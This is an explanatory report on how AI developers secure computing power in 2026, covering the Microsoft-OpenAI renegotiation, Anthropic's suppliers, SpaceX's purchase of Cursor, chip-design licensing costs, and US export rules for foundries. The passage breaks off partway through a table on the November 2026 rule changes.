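### Microsoft and OpenAI after April 2026

By early 2026 OpenAI was renting computing power from several cloud companies, but Microsoft still had the exclusive right to sell OpenAI's models through its cloud. This made it harder for OpenAI to reach businesses that used other clouds. In an April memo cited by the website index.vn, OpenAI's chief revenue officer, Denise Dresser, complained that the partnership "limits enterprise reach."

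Amazon had offered an alternative in February, when it agreed to invest up to $50 billion in OpenAI. OpenAI added $100 billion over eight years to its existing $38 billion contract with Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business. If Amazon invests the full amount, it will have supplied half the money for the addition. OpenAI also planned to buy two gigawatts of capacity on Trainium, Amazon's own AI chip. Directions on Microsoft (2026) reports that Microsoft hinted at disputing the deal but took no legal action.

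On April 27 Microsoft gave up its exclusive right to sell OpenAI's models. In exchange, it no longer has to pay OpenAI a share of what it earns from reselling OpenAI's products, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Breaks Free From Exclusive AI Pact With Microsoft* (2026). The table compares the terms Microsoft (2026) announced with earlier ones.

| Subject | Earlier terms | Terms since April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
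| OpenAI's cloud suppliers | Microsoft only, until January 2025 | Microsoft is the primary supplier, alongside others |
| Sale of OpenAI's models by cloud companies | Microsoft only | Any cloud, but products normally launch first on Microsoft's |
| OpenAI's payments to Microsoft | A share of revenue, with an end date tied to a technical milestone | The same percentage through 2030, up to a total cap |
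| Microsoft's payments to OpenAI | A share of revenue from OpenAI models on Microsoft's cloud | None |
| Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology | Exclusive license | Nonexclusive license through 2032 |

OpenAI's payments used to depend on whether it had reached artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches or exceeds human intelligence. That definition is vague, so the companies had reason to argue over it. According to Quartz (2026), OpenAI pays 20% of its revenue. Particle News, a news aggregator, puts the cap on these payments at $38 billion, but the companies' announcement does not include that figure. At 20%, OpenAI would reach that cap after $190 billion of revenue.

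OpenAI can now sell through any cloud and has a limit on what it owes Microsoft. Microsoft keeps its shares, a license for six more years, payments that no longer depend on OpenAI's technical progress, and a customer that has committed to spending a very large amount. OpenAI still grants some exclusivity, having made AWS the only outside cloud distributor of Frontier, its platform for businesses.

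### Anthropic's suppliers

Anthropic took money and compute from two competing hyperscalers, Amazon and Google. Amazon is its main cloud and training partner, but Anthropic also uses Google's TPUs and Nvidia's GPUs. Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner's *Where Dependence Sits* (2026) points out that Amazon did not receive rights to Anthropic's technology comparable to Microsoft's rights at OpenAI. Amazon acts more as a distributor, selling access to Anthropic's Claude models through its Bedrock service.

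The law firm also wrote that no revenue-sharing arrangements between Anthropic and Amazon had been widely reported. However, Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) cites a report that Anthropic gives its cloud partners about half of its gross margin on sales through their platforms. These payments came to $360 million in 2025, or 8% of Anthropic's revenue.

Anthropic's and OpenAI's reported revenues are hard to compare because their arrangements with cloud companies differ. If a business pays $100 to use Claude through a cloud company, and the computing costs $40, Anthropic records the full $100 as revenue. It then pays the $40, gives the cloud company half of the remaining $60 and keeps $30. Under OpenAI's earlier arrangement, Microsoft would have collected the $100, paid for the computing and given OpenAI $20. Since April, Microsoft has owed OpenAI nothing on such a sale.

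Anthropic has since added suppliers on simpler terms. Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026) reports that in May 2026 Anthropic agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, with lower fees in the first two months. The deal is an ordinary rental from a rival, with the 90-day exit clause described earlier. A developer with enough revenue can pay cash for extra capacity without including its shares or models in the deal.

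### Cursor and xAI

Anysphere, the startup that makes the coding assistant Cursor, wanted to train its own models but did not have enough chips. According to *SpaceX is working with Cursor*, xAI was reported in April 2026 to be renting Anysphere tens of thousands of chips. Two of Anysphere's senior engineering leaders had moved to xAI the month before.

About a week later, SpaceX, which had bought xAI in February, announced a much larger deal. Cursor would train on Colossus, xAI's data center complex in Memphis, which SpaceX says has the computing power of a million H100s. SpaceX would later either buy Cursor for $60 billion or pay it $10 billion for their joint work. Cursor said in a statement quoted by The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2026) that it had been "bottlenecked by compute."

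In return, Cursor contributed its product and access to professional software engineers, and gave SpaceX the option to buy the company. Sacra's *Why SpaceX bought Cursor* adds that xAI gained access to extensive data on how developers edit code and which suggestions they accept. xAI needed this data because its Grok models lagged behind competitors at coding.

Cursor also gave up a chance to stay independent. The Decoder reports that the company halted a funding round that would have valued it at $50 billion. Cursor was due $10 billion if SpaceX decided not to buy it. SpaceX presented this as payment for work, while The Information, as cited by The Decoder, described it as a breakup fee. The planned round suggests that money was not Cursor's main problem. It could probably have raised billions of dollars, but it would still have had to find a very large block of chips during a shortage.

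SpaceX signed a binding agreement to buy Cursor in June. Dina (2026) reports in *SpaceX makes its $60bn Cursor takeover official* that SpaceX would pay entirely in shares, priced at their average over the seven trading days before closing. Its option to buy Cursor had a fixed dollar price, so SpaceX gained from waiting while its market value rose. Sacra estimates that this value doubled from $1.25 trillion when SpaceX announced the option to $2.5 trillion, which halved the stake it had to give up.

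Nordqvist (2026) reports in *SpaceX completes all-stock Cursor acquisition at $60 billion implied value* that the merger took effect on August 14. Cursor became a subsidiary of its supplier less than four months after their partnership began. It gained access to far more chips than it could have rented on its own, but SpaceX now decides how many it gets.

### Bargaining power

A developer can negotiate better terms by making suppliers compete when several of them want its business and have capacity to offer. Besides the money they spend, OpenAI and Anthropic attract other businesses to a cloud that offers their models, and their use of a new chip helps persuade others to try it. Amazon and Google have another reason to compete for them, because each wants large users for its own chips.

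The timing of OpenAI's negotiations fits this explanation. Microsoft gave up its exclusive right two months after Amazon's offer, although Microsoft and OpenAI had been loosening their agreement since 2025 and Microsoft also received concessions. OpenAI could bargain this way only because its contract already allowed it to buy compute elsewhere. A smaller developer may find no second supplier with enough available chips, and may have to accept the first supplier's terms on equity and model rights.

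Switching clouds can be hard even after an exclusive contract ends, because engineers tune a model's software to the memory, arithmetic units and network of particular chips. Code written for CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform, does not run directly on Amazon's Trainium chips, which use a separate software kit called Neuron. To switch, a developer has to rewrite and test the affected code and move large amounts of data, for which the old cloud may charge a fee. It often also has to run both systems for a while.

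There is little public evidence of how long a move to a partner's cloud takes. FTC staff suggest that OpenAI was still moving to Microsoft's cloud 17 months after it agreed to do so in 2019. Their evidence is a single code change, labeled "move to azure", in the public files for an older model, GPT-2. This shows only that one piece of the work happened late, and the main systems may have moved sooner.

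Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner argues that companies can renegotiate contract rights but cannot remove deep technical dependence in the same way. Anthropic's experience supports a milder version of this argument. Anthropic runs its models on Amazon, Google and Nvidia chips, which shows that a developer with enough engineers can keep several versions of its software working. Yet Epoch AI estimates that Amazon's Trainium chips plausibly made up over half of Anthropic's computing capacity in late 2025. To leave Amazon, Anthropic would need to replace that capacity, which may be harder in a shortage than changing the code.

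Microsoft's technical ties to OpenAI have also outlasted its exclusive rights. In July 2026 Microsoft told investors that its own Maia 200 chip was running OpenAI's models. This shows that Microsoft is still building its hardware and services around a developer that now also sells through Microsoft's competitors. It does not prove that OpenAI depends on the chip, because Microsoft can use the chip to serve those models in its own products.

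Suppliers can also come to depend on their customers. Anthropic is by far the largest outside user of Amazon's Trainium chip, according to Epoch AI, so if it left, Amazon would have to find other customers willing to adapt their software to the chip. That gives Anthropic some protection against a sudden price increase or loss of access. Cursor had no comparable leverage over SpaceX, which could rent the same Nvidia chips to many other companies.

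## Licensing a chip design

A firm that does not want to rely on a cloud company can have its own AI chip made. Designing one from scratch takes several years and hundreds of engineers, so some firms license a design from another company and pay a foundry to manufacture it. These firms own their chips and avoid paying Nvidia's profit margin, but they take on the cost and risk of developing a chip.

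### What a license transfers

Most processor licenses provide code that describes the circuits and what they do at each tick of the chip's clock. Engineers call this register-transfer level (RTL) code and use software to turn it into a layout of transistors and wires. The licensee usually also receives test programs for checking that the processor works inside the new chip, a compiler that translates the licensee's programs into the processor's commands, and help from the licensor's engineers. The contract specifies how many chip designs the licensee may use the processor in and whether it may change the code.

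An instruction-set license covers much less. An instruction set is the list of commands a processor understands, such as "add these two numbers," and the licensee must still design the circuits that carry them out. Arm, a British company, charges for its instruction set, while anyone may use the open standard RISC-V for free. Shilov (2026) reports in *Nuvacore reveals unconventional Core First CPU IP design strategy* that the startup Nuvacore is designing its processor first and will choose the instruction set as late as possible.

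A ready-made core is a complete processor design that the licensee places in a larger chip. For example, Intel reportedly gave the startup RosaicLabs the RTL for a small core, the first time in a decade that it had licensed a core using x86, the instruction set of most PCs (Shilov, *Intel licenses Atom-class x86 cores to startup*, July 2026).

Arm's and Intel's cores are central processing units (CPUs), which run general software. An AI server needs CPUs to manage its work, but its AI chips do most of the arithmetic. A firm that wants to make an AI chip therefore needs an accelerator design, which includes the arithmetic units and the software for running AI models on them. The startups Oxmiq and Tenstorrent license such designs.

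With a custom chip, the customer specifies what it needs and a partner such as Broadcom does much of the design work. The partner contributes its own circuit blocks, prepares the layout and usually arranges manufacturing. The customer typically pays a development fee and then buys the finished chips at a price that includes the partner's profit.

### Fees and royalties

Most licensors charge an upfront fee and a royalty on each chip. The licensee owes the fee even if its chip never reaches production. In the year to March 2026, Arm earned $2.3 billion from license fees and $2.6 billion from royalties, according to heise online's *ARM*. Arm bases its royalties on the price of the processor, so it earns far more from a data center chip than from a cheap phone chip. Its royalties average about 9 cents a chip, according to a calculation in Live in the Future's blog post *Only 7 Companies Can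 Afford Custom AI Chips*.

Arm also offers Flexible Access, a plan that suits small customers. A firm can experiment with many of Arm's designs cheaply and pays license fees only for those it uses in a finished chip design. Hundreds of firms already have licensing agreements for CPU designs. In March 2026, Arm had 329 agreements under Flexible Access and 56 under Total Access, its plan for firms that want most of its catalog.

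### From license to working chip

The licensee still has a long way to go after it signs:

1. The firm decides which models the chip will run, how much memory it needs and how many chips must work together.
2. It licenses a core and any other blocks it lacks, such as memory controllers and links to other chips.
3. Engineers connect the blocks and test the design in simulation. They may also load it onto a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip whose circuits they can reconfigure. An FPGA is much slower than a finished chip but fast enough to try out real software.
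4. They turn the RTL into a layout for one foundry's manufacturing process and check its timing, power use and heat. If the firm changes foundries, they must redo most of this work.
5. They send the layout to the foundry, a step called tape-out. The foundry makes masks, the stencils for printing circuits on wafers.
6. The foundry and a packaging company produce the first chips.
7. Engineers power up these chips, look for faults and adapt the software. A serious fault in the circuits can require new masks and a wait of several months.
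8. The firm orders chips in volume and has servers built around them.

The license spares the firm most of the work of designing the core, but little of the work that follows. AlphaSense's *ARM Holdings PLC Earnings* summarizes Arm as saying that new licenses typically support royalty growth over the following 12 to 24 months. At that pace, a firm that signed in December 2026 would have chips between December 2027 and December 2028. An AI chip may take longer, because Arm's designs are mature and many of its customers have made chips before. Rental prices can change sharply within weeks, so a firm that licenses a design to escape a shortage may receive its chips after the shortage has ended.

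### Oxmiq's licensable GPU

Raja Koduri, who led graphics chip development at AMD and Intel, founded Oxmiq Labs to license GPU designs the way Arm licenses CPU designs. In July 2026 Oxmiq raised $35 million, which brought its total funding to $60 million. Oxmiq wants to spare its customers a development program that costs hundreds of millions of dollars (Dina, 2026, *Raja Koduri’s Oxmiq raises $35m to rent out AI chip design*).

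Oxmiq's design, OxCore, combines three processors that chipmakers often put on separate chips. One is a GPU that can run programs written for Nvidia's CUDA. Another does the matrix arithmetic that makes up most of an AI model's work, and a CPU coordinates the two. *Legendary GPU architect Raja Koduri's new startup leverages RISC-V* (Tom's Hardware) reports that OxCore uses the free RISC-V instruction set.

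A second product, OxQuilt, helps customers combine several small dies, called chiplets, in one package. Customers can choose the foundry process, the type of memory and the packaging, whereas most AI chip designs work with only one combination. In *Koduri builds the Arm model for AI GPUs*, Peddie suggests that a customer with a tight budget might choose an older process and less external memory. This choice could help a firm that cannot get the scarcest components. Peddie also writes that Oxmiq can serve different customers without the cost of redesigning chips, but a new die or package would still need its own layout and tests.

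OxCore does not yet exist as a finished chip. OXMIQ Labs' *OXMIQ Raises $35 Million to Scale OxCoreTM Architecture* says the design runs on FPGAs. Peddie points out that this does not prove how well a production chip would perform. Customers also need tested layouts, memory interfaces, packaging methods and firmware, the basic software that controls the hardware. Oxmiq has about 45 employees and plans to stay below 100, so customers would probably have to do much of this work themselves or pay others to do it.

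Some of Oxmiq's investors could help turn the design into products. They include Samsung's venture fund, the chip company MediaTek and the venture arm of Pegatron, which manufactures electronics for other firms. Another investor, AM Intelligence Labs, is working with Oxmiq on large data centers planned in India. In its statement about the investment, MediaTek emphasized AI that runs on users' devices, so the first OxCore chips may not be for data centers.

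### Arm and Tenstorrent

Cloud companies already use Arm's technology on a large scale. Amazon's Graviton, Google's Axion and Microsoft's Cobalt are Arm-based CPUs, and MarketBeat's *ARM Q4 Earnings Call Highlights* reports that Arm's data center royalties more than doubled in a year. Google pairs its Axion CPUs with its TPUs. Arm's success shows that a licensed design can work in an AI data center, but these companies did not license their AI chips from Arm.

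Arm has gradually taken over more of its customers' work. Its Compute Subsystems contain cores that Arm has already connected to the other main parts of a processor. The newsletter More Than Moore counted 16 licenses for these subsystems at 10 companies in mid-2025, six of them for infrastructure chips. Arm has since begun offering a finished data center processor, the AGI CPU. MarketBeat puts demand for it at over $2 billion for the two fiscal years to March 2028 and reports that supply is limiting production. Arm now competes with some of its licensees for customers and manufacturing capacity.

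Tenstorrent is a closer comparison to Oxmiq because it designs AI processors and also uses RISC-V. Move the Needle's *Tenstorrent raises $1.5bn to scale its alternative to Nvidia’s AI computing* (2026) reports that customers can buy Tenstorrent's Galaxy servers or license its designs for their own chips. The servers contain Tenstorrent's own chips, so they prove that its AI design works in a finished chip, but not that a licensee can get the design into a data center.

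Selling hardware also takes far more money than licensing. Rojas (2026) reports in *Tenstorrent raises $1.5 billion to challenge Nvidia on AI chips* that Tenstorrent will use its October funding to deploy Galaxy servers at scale. That round was 25 times Oxmiq's total funding. Tenstorrent also invested in Oxmiq's first round, and its chief executive, Jim Keller, joined Oxmiq's board in July.

### Custom-chip partners and Amazon's deals

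Broadcom is the largest custom-chip partner. A Live in the Future post puts the company's share of custom AI chip design at more than 70% and its backlog of AI chip orders at $73 billion. The post lists Google, Meta, OpenAI, Anthropic and Apple as customers. Large firms can buy Nvidia's chips but want cheaper ones that suit their own models. The post cites a Counterpoint Research finding that Google's TPUv7 had a 44% lower total cost of ownership than Nvidia's Blackwell.

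Amazon, which already designs its own Trainium chips, partnered with Qualcomm in September 2026 to work on several generations of custom inference chips and on optical links for data centers (Qualcomm, 2026). Futurum's *Qualcomm Lands $60 Billion Custom Silicon and 1.6T Optics Deal with AWS* points out that Qualcomm's announcement contains no product names, volumes or delivery dates.

Qualcomm also gave Amazon a warrant, which lets it buy up to 25 million Qualcomm shares at a fixed price of $161.26 each until September 2036, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Qualcomm hands Amazon $4B of warrants to build custom silicon for AWS*. Amazon received the right to 3.75 million of the shares immediately because of purchases it had already committed to. It earns the rest as it orders and pays for up to $60 billion of Qualcomm's products. Lilly (2026), in *Qualcomm Strikes Major Amazon AWS Deal For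 Custom AI Data Center Chips*, describes the $60 billion as a commitment, but Channel Insider's *Amazon Could Acquire $4B Qualcomm Stake Under AWS AI Deal* says Amazon has not committed to spend that much.

Amazon would have to pay roughly $4 billion for all the shares covered by the warrant, a figure often given as the warrant's value. Amazon profits only if the shares trade above $161.26. If the price doubled from $161.26 and Amazon had earned every share, it would gain about $4 billion, or 6.7% of the $60 billion. The warrant thus works like a volume discount whose size depends on Qualcomm's share price. KSL's *Qualcomm strikes AI chip deal with Amazon* reports that Google has a similar arrangement with the chip designer Marvell for a stake worth up to $12.2 billion.

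Three weeks after the Qualcomm deal, Amazon's cloud business agreed to license chip designs from Synopsys for more than $1 billion over several years. Synopsys mainly makes software for designing chips, but it also licenses blueprints for parts of chips. Nellis (2026) reports in *Synopsys, Amazon Web Services sign chip design licensing deal* that these licenses brought in $1.75 billion in Synopsys's latest fiscal year. Amazon will get blueprints adapted to particular types of chip, though neither company has said which of Amazon's chips will use them.

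It is also unclear how much of a processor Amazon is licensing. Nellis reports that Synopsys has moved into complex designs such as computing cores, but Electronics Media's *Synopsys Enters Definitive Agreement with GlobalFoundries* reports that Synopsys agreed to sell its processor design business and focus on other parts, including the interfaces that connect chips. Synopsys is also moving to a fee plus a royalty, according to the companies' announcement in Design & Reuse's *Synopsys and Amazon Announce Strategic, Multi-year IP Agreement for Custom Silicon*. The royalty means Synopsys earns more as Amazon makes more chips, which gives it a reason to favor high-volume customers.

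### Which designs have reached data centers

The table includes two designs not described above. Rhea1 is a CPU from SiPearl, a smaller European firm, and the C1000 is a data center CPU that Qualcomm announced in June 2026.

| Design | What the chip's developer obtained | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Graviton, Axion and Cobalt CPUs | Arm technology | In data centers |
| Google's TPUs | Design work by Broadcom | In data centers |
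| Tenstorrent's Galaxy servers | No outside license for the AI design | On sale |
| SiPearl's Rhea1 | Arm technology | First chips powered on in May; due at the end of 2026 for a supercomputer in Germany |
| Qualcomm's C1000 | Qualcomm's own product | Planned for Meta from 2028 |
| Amazon's chips with Qualcomm | Design work by Qualcomm | No products or dates announced |
| Chips based on OxCore | Oxmiq's accelerator design | Design runs on FPGAs only |

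Nvidia has also turned a licensed accelerator design into a product. Its Groq 3 LPX racks use technology from the startup Groq, which now plans to deploy the racks itself, according to Downing (2026) in *Former Groq engineers sue board over $20 billion Nvidia deal*. Nvidia, the licensee, was the leading AI chip company and had its own engineers, software and manufacturing contracts.

### The cost of a licensed chip

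A firm can compare licensing with in-house design by spreading the fixed costs over the number of chips it will make:

design cost per chip = F / N + r

F is the fixed cost of developing the chip, N is the number of chips and r is the royalty per chip. Suppose an in-house program costs $500 million with no royalty, and a licensed program costs $110 million plus a royalty of $1,500 per chip. The $110 million consists of a $10 million license fee and $100 million for layout, testing, masks and software.

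| Chips made | In-house design cost per chip | Licensed design cost per chip |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | $500,000 | $111,500 |
| 5,000 | $100,000 | $23,500 |
| 20,000 | $25,000 | $7,000 |
| 100,000 | $5,000 | $2,600 |
| 260,000 | $1,923 | $1,923 |
| 1,000,000 | $500 | $1,610 |

Above 260,000 chips, the royalties exceed the $390 million that the license saves, so in-house design becomes cheaper. This helps explain why the largest companies do much of their own chip design.

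Only some of these assumptions are based on published figures. Live in the Future attributes the $500 million to Reuters and gives a range of $300 million to $1 billion for an advanced AI chip. The break-even point over that range is about 127,000 to 593,000 chips. The post also assumes a license fee of $5 million to $10 million and estimates that Arm collects about 3.5% of the value of the chips that use its designs. That royalty would be $1,050 on a $30,000 chip and would raise the break-even point from 260,000 to about 371,000 chips. Oxmiq has not published its prices.

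The $100 million estimate for the remaining work is the least certain figure. If that work cost $200 million, each licensed chip would cost $12,000 instead of $7,000 at a volume of 20,000 chips. A fault that required new masks would raise the cost further.

AI may also reduce the advantage of licensing by making in-house design cheaper. *AI agents design an entirely new CPU architecture from scratch, startup claims* (Downing, 2026) reports on Frostbite, a CPU designed by AI agents that delivered 4.59 times the performance per watt of a simple core in tests before manufacture. If such tools cut the cost of an in-house program to $200 million and the licensed program still cost $110 million, the break-even point would fall to 60,000 chips. But licensees could also use AI to cut their own layout and testing costs.

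### Whether licensing helps small firms

Live in the Future argues that licensing could open custom chips to far smaller companies. It extrapolates that about 200 organizations could use such chips and estimates that only seven have programs to make them. It calculates that a firm that licenses a design could recover its costs on about 333 chips instead of 16,700. Even a robotics company with $80 million in annual revenue could then afford a custom chip.

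The figure of 333 comes from dividing a $10 million license fee by a chip price of $30,000. It leaves out the layout, testing, masks and software, and the cost of manufacturing each chip. Dividing fixed costs of $110 million by the same price gives about 3,700 chips. With those fixed costs, the robotics company would have to spend more than a year's revenue before it had a product.

A small firm should also compare the licensed chip with buying from Nvidia. Suppose an Nvidia B200 costs $35,000, and the firm can make an equally fast chip for $6,400, Epoch AI's estimate of Nvidia's production cost. After the royalty, the firm saves $27,100 per chip, so it needs about 4,100 chips to recover its $110 million. That many B200s would cost about $142 million. If the licensed chip is only half as fast, the firm needs about 11,500 of them, which would replace about $200 million of B200s. A small firm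 would probably also pay more than Nvidia for manufacturing and memory.

Licensing therefore saves money only for firms that would otherwise spend well over $100 million on chips. It does little to help a firm that lacks capital, because most of the $110 million is due before the first chip works. A firm that rents chips can start with a few and stop if its product fails.

Software adds to the risk. Oxmiq says its OxPython software runs existing CUDA programs on OxCore without changes, and it has demonstrated the software on Tenstorrent's hardware. Live in the Future notes that no public test has covered production-scale work, and that AMD and Intel have spent years on alternatives to CUDA with mixed results. Peddie adds that a data center's drivers, monitoring tools and model-serving software are also built for Nvidia hardware. An operator may earn nothing from a rack of new chips until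 engineers adapt all of these.

AI is making some of this work much faster. In *Anthropic says Claude Mythos Preview cut AMD MI355X onboarding*, Downing (2026) reports that Anthropic's model took about three days to prepare AMD's MI355X chip to process prompts for one AI model, work that had previously taken up to 12 months. Claude wrote almost all of the kernels, the low-level programs that do the arithmetic. AMD's chip was already on the market and its software had been in development for years, so a new licensed chip would probably take longer. Still, a small firm with access to a strong coding model needs fewer specialists than it did a year ago.

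The recent large deals offer little evidence that licensing widens access. Amazon can already buy Nvidia's chips and designs its own, and it could offer Qualcomm potential orders worth $60 billion. A startup that needs 2,000 chips doesn't have that bargaining power. Oxmiq might take such a customer more seriously than Broadcom would, since a $10 million fee alone would equal a sixth of all the money Oxmiq has raised.

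Small firms may gain more from licensing if another company makes the chips. A chip company or neocloud could license OxCore, spread the fixed costs over many customers, and sell or rent them the chips. Peddie suggests that neoclouds could prepay for tape-outs and production capacity. Their customers would then have an alternative to Nvidia without developing a chip themselves, but a supplier would again decide who gets capacity.

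## Getting a licensed design manufactured

To get compute from a licensed chip design, a firm needs a foundry, a packaging company and, for most AI chips, a maker of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) to accept its orders. Any of them may turn down a small order when capacity is short. US export law can also stop a foundry from filling an order it would otherwise accept.

### How suppliers divide scarce capacity

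A rejected customer has few alternatives. Akimitsu measures concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, which adds up the squares of companies' percentage market shares and reaches 10,000 for a monopoly. Advanced packaging scores 8,100 and HBM 4,174. These markets are as concentrated as ones with about 1.2 and 2.4 equal-sized companies, respectively (10,000 divided by the score).

Foundries plan production based on their customers' forecasts. A new factory costs billions of dollars and takes years to build, so a foundry wants evidence that the orders will come. Customers provide that evidence by committing to large volumes, paying in advance or ordering reliably for many years. By October 2025, Nvidia had $50.3 billion in outstanding commitments to its suppliers.

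A small firm cannot match that. The firm that needs about 4,100 chips to recover the cost of a licensed design would place an order worth about $26 million, at $6,400 a chip. If each chip combines two dies of 800 square millimeters, and 40 of the 60 or so dies on a wafer work, the firm needs about 205 wafers. TSMC processes more than 100,000 wafers a month on its most advanced lines, so it could easily fit the order in but would lose little by refusing it.

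Small customers often go through design-service companies such as Global Unichip and Alchip, which place orders with TSMC for many clients. For prototypes, several firms can share one set of masks and one batch of wafers. This is a cheap way to test a design, but it does not reserve capacity for volume production.

Packaging is harder to get. Morgan Stanley estimated in 2025 that Nvidia alone would take about 60% of the world's CoWoS packaging capacity in 2026. Amkor, ASE and Intel offer alternatives, but engineers have to adapt a chip's layout to each packaging method.

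Memory makers sell most HBM under contracts that fix price and volume about a year ahead. They also spend months testing their memory with each customer's chip, which is hard to justify for a small order. According to Micron, HBM uses about three times as much wafer capacity as ordinary memory for the same number of bits, so a memory maker gives up other sales to produce it.

These contracts left newcomers little HBM in 2026. SK Hynix said in October 2025 that it had sold its entire 2026 output, and Micron said in December 2025 that it had agreed prices and volumes for all its 2026 HBM. A firm whose design was ready in late 2026 was in practice bargaining for supply in 2027 or later. The November fall in chip rental prices may eventually free some capacity, but only if the largest designers cut their committed orders.

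Akimitsu argues that a higher price for a scarce input barely changes the cost of the final product, so the main danger is losing the input altogether. This is true of packaging, which accounts for about $1,100 of a chip that Nvidia sells for $35,000. A price increase for high-bandwidth memory (HBM) would matter more to a firm that makes its own chips, because Epoch AI estimates that memory is about 45% of the production cost and the firm lacks Nvidia's profit margin to absorb the increase.

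The US government also influences who gets foundry capacity. Its January 2026 rule on chip sales to China (Federal Register, 2026) requires an exporter to address the use of foundry capacity that could otherwise produce similar or more advanced chips.

### AMD's venture with Hygon

The chip company AMD licensed a processor design to Chinese partners in 2016, before the US had export controls on AI chips. Its main partner was Tianjin Haiguang Advanced Technology Investment Company (THATIC), whose backers included the Chinese Academy of Sciences. THATIC agreed to pay $293 million in license fees, plus royalties on sales.

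The partners set up two joint ventures. AMD owned 51% of the first, which held the x86 technology, and 30% of the second, Hygon, which designed the chips. This structure probably helped AMD comply with its own x86 agreement with Intel. Hygon's first processor, Dhyana, was a CPU rather than an AI chip. It closely resembled AMD's first EPYC server chips but used Chinese encryption standards.

US agencies did not block the deal. AMD says it briefed the Commerce and Defense departments beforehand and heard no objections. But in June 2019 the Commerce Department put both ventures on its Entity List, so suppliers needed a license to send them US technology. AMD stopped supporting the ventures and did not license its later designs to them.

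The Entity List cut Hygon off from further help, but the company kept the design and the engineers who had learned from it. It continued to develop processors and listed its shares in Shanghai in 2022.

### Sophgo and Huawei

The Sophgo case involved access to a foundry rather than to a design. Huawei had its own AI chip designs, but since 2020 US rules had barred foundries that use American technology, including TSMC, from making Huawei's chips without a license. In October 2024 the research firm TechInsights took apart a Huawei Ascend 910B and found a die made by TSMC. Reuters reported that the die matched one TSMC had made for Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer linked to the cryptocurrency-equipment maker Bitmain.

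TSMC stopped supplying Sophgo and notified the US and Taiwanese governments. Sophgo denied any business relationship with Huawei. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, reported in 2025 that TSMC had made more than two million such dies and that Huawei had obtained them.

The US government responded in November 2024 by ordering TSMC to stop shipping certain advanced AI chips to Chinese customers. In January 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) added 16 companies, including Sophgo, to the Entity List. Fourteen were in China and two in Singapore. BIS issued new rules for foundries at about the same time. In April 2025, Reuters reported that TSMC could face a penalty of $1 billion or more.

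Huawei's supply ended when TSMC stopped shipping, so unlike Hygon, it did not gain a lasting ability from the arrangement. But TSMC had already delivered enough dies for about a million of Huawei's later Ascend 910C chips, which use two dies each.

### The presumption against advanced chips

BIS had told foundries to investigate orders for chips with HBM and more than 50 billion transistors. It then found that chips with fewer transistors could exceed the performance limits. A customer could also order dies that looked harmless and have another company package several of them into a restricted chip. The foundry might not find out, because some contracts prevented foundries from examining the design files.

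The Bureau of Industry and Security therefore reversed the burden of proof. Its January 2025 rule covers logic chips made with a 16/14-nanometer or more advanced process, and any chip with non-planar transistors, which rise above the silicon surface. A foundry or packaging company must presume that such a chip is a restricted data center chip, even if the customer describes it as a phone chip. If the company cannot overcome the presumption, it must follow the export rules for restricted chips.

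There are two ways to overcome it. A trusted designer can vouch for the chip's performance, or a trusted company can package the chip and vouch for its transistor count.

#### Approved and authorized designers

An approved designer is a company that the US government has vetted and put on a public list. It can overcome the presumption with a datasheet or other statement showing that the chip's total processing performance (TPP) and performance density are below the limits. The original list had 33 companies, almost all of them large, including Nvidia, AMD, Amazon, Broadcom, MediaTek and Sony.

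Smaller firms can apply if they have designed chips or have credible plans to do so. A committee of several US agencies considers their compliance record, their foreign relationships and their ability to prevent misuse, among other things. Companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in Macau or Country Group D:5 cannot apply.

An authorized designer can vouch for its chips in the same way without being on the list. It must have its headquarters in Taiwan or in Country Group A:1 or A:5, which consist largely of US allies and members of export control agreements. Neither the designer nor its ultimate parent can be located in Macau or a D:5 country. The designer must also give the foundry information about itself, which the foundry reports to BIS every quarter along with a list of the products and quantities sold.

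This status will become temporary after December 31, 2026. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026) postponed the change from April 13. Once it takes effect, a designer will count as authorized only if it has applied for approval, and only for 180 days after applying. A firm that applies on December 31 will lose the status on June 29, 2027, unless the bureau approves it first. The extension's summary describes December 31 as the application deadline, but the regulation itself sets none, so it is unclear whether a startup founded in 2027 could use the 180-day period.

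#### The transistor and packaging tests

A chip from any other designer can pass if the foundry packages it outside Macau and the D:5 countries, or if an approved packaging company does so. The packager must confirm that the finished package has fewer than 30 billion transistors. For chips without HBM, the limit rises to 35 billion for shipments in 2027 and 40 billion from 2029. The Bureau of Industry and Security set no higher limit for 2028, which looks like a drafting error.

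The packager can estimate the count by multiplying the die's area by the highest transistor density that the process allows:

approximate transistor count = transistor density × die area

The table uses approximate densities for TSMC's processes.

| Process | Transistors per square millimeter | Largest total die area under 30 billion transistors |
|---|---|---|
| 16 nm | 29 million | 1,030 mm² |
| 7 nm | 91 million | 330 mm² |
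| 5 nm | 138 million | 217 mm² |

Standard chipmaking equipment can print dies of up to about 858 square millimeters, so a single 16-nanometer die always falls under the transistor limit. Many phone and car chips also fall under it, but Nvidia's H100, with 80 billion transistors on an 814-square-millimeter die, is far over. The formula can overstate the number of transistors, so in borderline cases the packager may estimate the number from the design file instead.

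### The November 2026 changes

The packaging tests let designers use advanced foundries without US vetting. ETNews (2026), a South Korean technology newspaper, reports that small designers without approved status were the main users of this route. US officials worried that Chinese companies could set up front companies in Southeast Asia and order chips just below the transistor limit.

An interim final rule that took effect on November 19 removes this option for unapproved designers in places to which advanced chip exports need a license, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). According to ETNews, these places are Country Groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, plus Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's summary, adds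 that the location of a designer's ultimate parent also counts. A Taiwanese subsidiary of a Chinese company is therefore affected.

| Designer and its ultimate parent | Ways to overcome the presumption before November 19 | Ways since then |
|---|---|---|
| Approved designer | Its own statement, or the packaging tests | No change |
| Authorized designer in Taiwan or Country Group A:1 or A:5 | Its own statement, or the packaging tests | No change, but the status becomes temporary after December 31 |
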